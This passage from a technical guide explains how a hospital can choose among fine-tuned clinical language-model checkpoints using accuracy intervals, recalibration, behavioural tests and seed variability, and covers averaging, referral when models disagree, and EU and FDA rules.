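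Finally, developers can train a model to pass a published test. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023) reports that models fine-tuned on cases from behavioural test suites scored much higher on the kinds of behaviour those cases covered, but could get worse at other behaviours and on ordinary data. Some models passed the tests with degenerate solutions that ruined their ordinary accuracy. A hospital can guard against this by publishing the expected behaviours and a few examples while keeping the test notes private. It should also keep some kinds of edit entirely private, since a model that had learned only one kind of edit would still pass when that edit was reworded.

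## Choosing a model when benchmark scores are close

A hospital comparing several checkpoints will often find that one has a slightly higher AUROC while another does better in the behavioural tests. It needs a rule for weighing these results, and it should write the rule down before seeing them. The procedure below uses accuracy to exclude weak candidates and behaviour to choose among the rest:

1. Fine-tune every checkpoint with several seeds, and keep each one whose accuracy is not distinguishably worse than the best.
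2. Recalibrate the predicted risks on local patients.
3. Reject candidates that fail the behavioural requirements.
4. Among the remaining checkpoints, prefer the one whose behaviour varies least between seeds.
5. Confirm the choice on patients who played no part in the earlier steps.
6. Record the checkpoint, seed and settings.
7. Repeat the tests whenever the base model changes.

### Three candidates for one hospital

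Suppose a hospital wants to predict death from admission notes and fine-tunes checkpoints X, Y and Z with ten seeds each. It sets aside 2,000 patients for recalibration, 10,000 for comparing the candidates and the 5,000 most recent for a final check. About 10% of its patients die.

Its clinicians require that changing the stated age from 50 to 80 raise the mean predicted risk by at least two percentage points. They base this limit on death rates among patients with similar medical histories. They also require that a paraphrase or a change of gender move the mean risk by less than half a point. All 30 runs meet those two requirements, so the invented results below cover only accuracy, calibration and age:

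| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AUROC | 0.846 | 0.842 | 0.837 |
| Difference from X, with 95% interval | | −0.004 (−0.016 to 0.008) | −0.009 (−0.021 to 0.003) |
| Mean predicted risk before recalibration | 31% | 12% | 22% |
| Mean age effect after recalibration, in points | 0.5 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Age effect, lowest and highest run | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 8.2 | 3.6 to 5.1 |
| Runs that meet the age requirement | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

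X has the highest AUROC, but the intervals for the other two models' differences from X both include zero, so the team keeps all three candidates. This rule alone is too lenient for a hospital with few patients, because even a poor model could have an interval wide enough to include zero. The hospital therefore also decides in advance to accept an AUROC loss of at most 0.025, and keeps a candidate only if its whole interval lies above −0.025. If the intervals are too wide to meet this condition, the hospital needs data from more patients.

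Recalibration comes before the behavioural tests because it changes the size of every effect measured in percentage points. A common method fits two numbers, a and b, to the local outcomes:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the model's original risk and p′ is the recalibrated one. Each run needs its own constants a and b. The constant a moves all the risks up or down, and b makes them more or less extreme. A value of a that lowers a 30% risk to 10% also shrinks an age effect of 4 points (from 30% to 34%) to 1.8 points (from 10% to 11.8%), which is below the clinicians' limit.

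X then fails the age requirement in every run. Before rejecting the most accurate candidate, the team should check whether the failure matters to real patients, since the requirement could be wrong. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 patients are over 80 and have short medical histories. X predicts 20 deaths among them, and 44 occur. The group is too small to affect the AUROC much, but the hospital would be underestimating the risk of patients whose main warning sign is their age. If X had predicted about 44 deaths, the clinicians would have had reason to reconsider their limit.

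Y passes on average, but three of its ten runs fall below the limit. The hospital could deploy one of the seven that pass, but when it retrains the model on next year's records, it will get a new run from the same wide range. The number of failures is weak evidence against Y, because a difference between three in ten and none in ten could easily be chance. Z had no failures, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. The spread is much better evidence, because the age effect has a standard deviation of 2.5 points in Y and 0.5 in Z. The variances therefore differ by a factor of 25, and with ten runs each, a factor of about four would be significant.

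The procedure compares stability only among candidates that have passed the behavioural tests, because stability is only useful in a model that behaves well. X's age effect varies even less than Z's, because age never affects X's output.

The hospital chooses Z, which has the lowest AUROC. In 1,000 random pairs, each with one patient who died and one who survived, Z ranks about nine fewer pairs correctly than X, and that difference may be due to chance.

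The team then tests Z on the 5,000 patients it has kept back. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting studies of clinical prediction models, defines evaluation data as data from people whose records were not used to train, tune or select the model. If Z failed, the team could not test Y on the same patients as if they were untouched, because their outcomes would have influenced the choice of Y. Even a good result would not guarantee that Z performs well in another place or period, which is why Collins and colleagues write that there is "no such thing as a validated prediction model".

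The record should let somebody else rebuild the model and understand its behaviour. It should contain the exact checkpoint file, tokenizer, seed, software versions, recalibration constants, every training setting and the results of the rejected candidates. Because Van Aken and colleagues did not report whether they had used class balancing, readers cannot tell why PubMedBERT predicted almost three times as many deaths as BioBERT.

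A new version of the base model is a new checkpoint, even if its name and published scores hardly change. The hospital should fine-tune it with several seeds and compare it with the current model on the same notes. It can't carry over the old recalibration constants or assume that the age effect will stay the same.

Thirty fine-tuning runs are practical for encoders with 110 million weights but may not be for large decoders. A team can run fewer by starting with three per checkpoint and dropping any checkpoint that fails a requirement by a wide margin in all three. A linear probe can help the team decide which checkpoints to try first, though its value for clinical models is unproven.

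### Picking the best seed

Developers often run several seeds and keep the one with the highest validation score. How much they gain depends on how much of the spread between runs is real. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average score 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected improvement on new patients is smaller:

real gain = apparent gain × (real variance / total variance)

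By Jordan's figures, the best of ten runs of the smaller BERT model would appear 1.2 points better than average, but only 7% of the variance was real, so the expected gain is less than 0.1 points. For the larger BERT model, 86% of the variance was real, so an apparent gain of 3.4 points would shrink only to about 3.0. This second estimate is rough because scores from unstable training don't follow a bell curve.

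Choosing among seeds therefore helps avoid failed or collapsed runs but does little to improve stable ones. Even when runs differ, the validation set may not show it. Lockfisch and colleagues found that the accuracy of their retinal-scan models varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on the validation set but by three to six points on the test set. The test set was smaller, but that did not explain the difference. Its classes were also balanced, while those in the validation set were as uneven as in the training data. The seed on which Lockfisch and colleagues had tuned the settings did no better than the others.

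Picking a seed by its behaviour can work better, because a team can measure the average effect of an edit on thousands of notes. If one of Y's runs has an age effect of five points, that effect is a real property of the run. The team still can't infer from it how the next run will behave. Picking by behaviour also would not work for differences between small groups of patients, where Amir and colleagues found that fairness on validation data barely predicted fairness on test data.

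The apparent gain grows with the number of candidates, even if they are all equally good. Take models with a 10% error rate and 2,591 validation patients, where chance alone gives the runs a standard deviation of 0.44 points:

| Equally good candidates | Expected lead of the best over the average, in points |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 |

A team that tries five checkpoints with 20 combinations of settings and ten seeds has 1,000 candidates. It can expect to find one with an error rate of 8.6% on the validation set but 10% on new patients. This is overfitting to the validation set, even though no training run used the validation patients. Repeated rounds make it worse, because each decision to keep a setting uses the same patients. A team can also overfit to behavioural tests if it keeps adjusting a model until it passes. A fixed list of candidates limits the overfitting,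 and a final test set used only once measures how much remains.

### Averaging predictions

Instead of choosing one run, a hospital can use several and average their predicted risks. Let pᵣ be the risk from run r, p̄ the average over all runs and y the outcome, which is 1 if the patient died and 0 if not. Then:

(y − p̄)² = average of (y − pᵣ)² − average of (pᵣ − p̄)²

The left side is the squared error of the averaged risk, and the last term measures how much the runs disagree. In an earlier example, half the models gave a patient a risk of 10% and half gave 70%. If the patient dies, the squared errors are 0.81 and 0.09, or 0.45 on average, while the averaged risk of 40% has a squared error of 0.36. Averaging reduces the squared error by 0.09, which is the variance of the risks. If the patient survives, the errors are smaller but the reduction is the same.

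Averaging the runs' predicted risks never gives a worse Brier score than the mean of their individual scores, though it can give a worse score than the best run. It also pulls extreme risks towards the middle, so the team should recalibrate the result. Averaging helps most with patients on whom the runs disagree, and it cannot correct a mistake that they all make.

For the same reason, averaging seeds can't remove a bias that every run inherits from the checkpoint. In the variance-components model, where a is the checkpoint's shift and e is the deviation of a single run, averaging n runs from one checkpoint leaves a variance of:

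variance of a + (variance of e) / n

Averaging more runs shrinks only the second term. In the earlier example with three checkpoints, the four runs from checkpoint C had a mean age effect of 2 points, and averaging 400 runs from C would also give about 2. If the correct effect is 6 points, the hospital's averaged model will be consistently off by about 4, where a single run would have been off by a little more or less.

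Averaging over different checkpoints also reduces the first term. Combining all the runs from A, B and C would give an age effect of 6. This helps only if the checkpoints err in different directions. Many clinical encoders descend from BERT, and all the candidates are trained on the same hospital's labels, so they may share errors that averaging can't remove.

### Referring patients when models disagree

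Averaging also hides the disagreement that produced a risk of 40%. A hospital can make use of that information by withholding a prediction when the models disagree and leaving the decision to a clinician. Lockfisch and colleagues tested a strict version of this rule, in which a group of models gives an answer only if they all agree. They then drew pairs of groups and measured how often both gave the same answer. The table shows one architecture for each kind of image:

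| Models in the group | Blood cells: referred | Blood cells: same answer | Breast ultrasounds: referred | Breast ultrasounds: same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 99.6% | 0% | 88.5% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 99.95% | 12.1% | 98.4% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 100% | 28.7% | 100% |

With five models, conflicting answers disappeared. Clinicians would have had to read a negligible share of the blood cell cases themselves, but more than a quarter of the ultrasounds.

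The 100% figure covers only the images that both groups answered. Chance still affects which patients the rule refers. Suppose 90% of all possible runs would call a patient high risk. Five runs would all agree 59% of the time, and the rule would refer the patient the other 41%. Two hospitals with separate groups of five would then handle this patient differently about 48% of the time, with one giving an automatic answer and the other a referral, which is still much safer than giving opposite answers.

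Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, studied a less strict rule on data about income, reoffending and credit. They resampled the training data 101 times, trained a model on each sample and measured self-consistency, the chance that two of the models agree about a person. If B₀ models predict one outcome and B₁ predict the other, with B models in all:

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

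Self-consistency is calculated the same way as pairwise agreement, but the differences between models come from the training data as well as from randomness in training. Cooper and colleagues required a self-consistency of at least 0.75. With 101 models, at least 87 must agree, because a split of 87 to 14 gives 0.76 and a split of 86 to 15 gives 0.74. The method returned the majority answer for people whose predictions met this requirement and abstained for the rest.

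On a census dataset for predicting income, a single model was wrong for about 17% of people on average. The group of models was wrong for about 8% of the people it gave an answer for, and the error rate among the others was close to 40%. These figures imply that the group abstained for roughly a quarter of people, so much of the improvement comes from leaving out the hard cases. On the reoffending data, almost half of the people would have fallen below the requirement for an answer, which would make the group much less useful.

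Abstention can also affect groups unequally. In the census data, the method abstained more often for men. Among the people who got an answer, the gap between women and men in the share of true cases missed fell from 6.3 percentage points to 4.1. On mortgage applications in New York, the same gap between Hispanic and other applicants rose from 0.7 points to 1.1, although the method missed fewer cases in both groups.

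Cooper and colleagues also tested a version that averages out some of the variation before applying the requirement. It abstained less often and more equally, but its error rate on the census data was 14%. A hospital would face the same choice between sending more patients to clinicians and accepting more errors.

Cooper and colleagues found that, on most of their datasets, single models often treated groups very differently, while the combined models came close to treating them equally. Much of the apparent unfairness therefore came from chance differences between the models they trained. This doesn't show that clinical models are fair on average, nor does it contradict the point about inherited bias, since models can be self-consistent and still wrong, as Cooper and colleagues acknowledge.

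Neither study measured whether clinicians did better on the cases referred to them. If a patient is hard for the models because the outcome is truly uncertain, a referral may take up a doctor's time without improving the decision. A hospital should test whether referrals help on a sample of cases before relying on the rule.

When models report a risk instead of a yes-or-no answer, the hospital can refer patients whose predicted risks fall on both sides of the treatment threshold. It should ignore small differences, since 6.9% and 7.1% are practically the same risk. Running five small encoders takes little compute. With LoRA, five fine-tuned versions can share one copy of a large base model, so they need little extra storage, though each prediction still needs five passes through the network. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest training a single model to imitate the group, which would reduce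 the compute needed but would require its own tests.

Five seeds will also miss some conflicts. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) trained sets of 253 decision trees to predict employment from US census data. The trees disagreed about fewer people when they all learned from the same records than when the researchers resampled the records or added noise. A hospital that wants to know how much a prediction depends on which patients were in the training data should resample those patients as well as change the seed.

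### The case for benchmark accuracy

A sceptic can object that this is too elaborate, and that a hospital should choose the model with the best benchmark score. Accuracy is easy to measure, means the same thing to every buyer and is based on recorded outcomes. Setting behavioural requirements takes clinicians' time and depends on their judgement, which may be wrong.

Higher accuracy also tends to reduce arbitrary predictions, because two models can disagree only when at least one is wrong. The networks that Lockfisch and colleagues tested mostly followed this pattern, even where a larger network was not more accurate. On abdominal scans, the middle-sized of three networks was less accurate than the other two and also agreed slightly less often. With one architecture on breast ultrasounds, however, the least accurate models disagreed with each other less than randomly selected models did,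 because they made mistakes on the same images.

The objection is strongest when one candidate is clearly more accurate. If X had an AUROC of 0.90 and Z had 0.84, rejecting X could lead to more deaths, so the hospital should first try to repair X. It could add older patients with short histories to the training data, or refer such patients to clinicians. The objection is weak when the gap is 0.009 and the interval includes zero, because the hospital then has no reason from the benchmark to prefer X and loses little by choosing based on behaviour.

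If every hospital followed the same ranking, they might all buy the same model, and a patient misjudged in one hospital would be misjudged in all of them. Suppose a model misses 20% of the patients who will die, and each patient passes through three hospitals. If all three hospitals use that model and see the same notes, the same 20% are missed at all three. If they instead use three models that each miss 20% but make independent errors, only 0.2³, or 0.8%, are missed at all three. Real models share many of their mistakes, especially if they come from the same checkpoint, so the true figure would be between 0.8% and 20%.

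When hospitals use different models, the errors fall on different patients, which helps mainly when a patient can get a second assessment. This variety does not reduce the number of errors at any one hospital, and it makes a patient's treatment depend more on which hospital they enter. If many hospitals share a model, a fault found at one can be corrected at all of them. It would therefore be hard to justify choosing a worse model for the sake of variety, but a hospital that wants an independent second opinion should get it from a model fine-tuned from a different base model.

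### What rules and reporting standards require

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" (Article 15). Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that average accuracy is not enough. The Act also requires technical documentation that covers accuracy for "specific persons" (Article 11 and Annex IV) and instructions that describe performance for specific persons "when appropriate" (Article 13). Frohnapfel and colleagues reason that if equally accurate models give conflicting predictions about a person, none of them performs reliably for that person.

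One proposal is for the company providing a system to also supply a few retrained alternatives. The hospital could then calculate a conflict ratio for each patient, which is the share of models that side with the minority. A split of seven to three gives 0.3, and an even split gives the maximum of 0.5. When the ratio is high, a person should take part in the decision. On a simplified reoffending dataset, 500 decision trees disagreed about 48% of people, compared with 52% for a full list of more than two million trees, so a modest number of models may be enough. Nobody can make such a full list for a neural network.

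Frohnapfel and colleagues present this as one possible way to comply, and they say their advice to a system's users goes beyond what the Act currently requires. The Act can also be read more narrowly. In both places it refers to "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could argue that reporting accuracy separately by sex or age group is enough.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products under Annex I, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality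 management, so companies still have no agreed method for measuring accuracy under the Act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mostly delayed the rules and left the underlying problems unsolved.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some prediction software. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can get future changes approved in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes, how it will develop and validate them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Other changes may still need one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

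The tests in this procedure would fit naturally in such a plan. A manufacturer could commit to retraining with ten seeds, set limits for the age effect, and agree not to release a version that exceeds them. This would be voluntary, since the FDA's general recommendation covers validation and impact but does not specify repeated runs.

The US rules may change soon. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI and monitor them after release. AI is also among its priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed a separate law for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves (RAPS, *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*).

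Reporting standards cover what researchers should publish about a model, not which model to use. TRIPOD+AI has 27 items and covers both regression and machine learning. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that the topics of an older checklist, MI-CLAIM, include selection of the final model and a reproducible pipeline. TRIPOD-LLM adapts TRIPOD to large language models, and researchers already use it for fine-tuned ones, as in the recent paper *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*.

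One reason for a separate reporting standard for language models is that a model can give different answers to the same input. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* makes this point about radiology and finds that TRIPOD+AI does not fully reflect it. But reporting this variation would not show how models fine-tuned on the same data differ from one another.

Compliance with TRIPOD-LLM is also patchy. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the checklist to published studies and found that they seldom reported measures to make their results reproducible. In *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, only one of eight studies cited the guideline.

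None of these laws, guidance documents and checklists appears to require developers to repeat fine-tuning with different seeds. A hospital buying a model will have to use the contract to ask for data on how much results vary between runs, along with each run's predictions on the hospital's own test notes.
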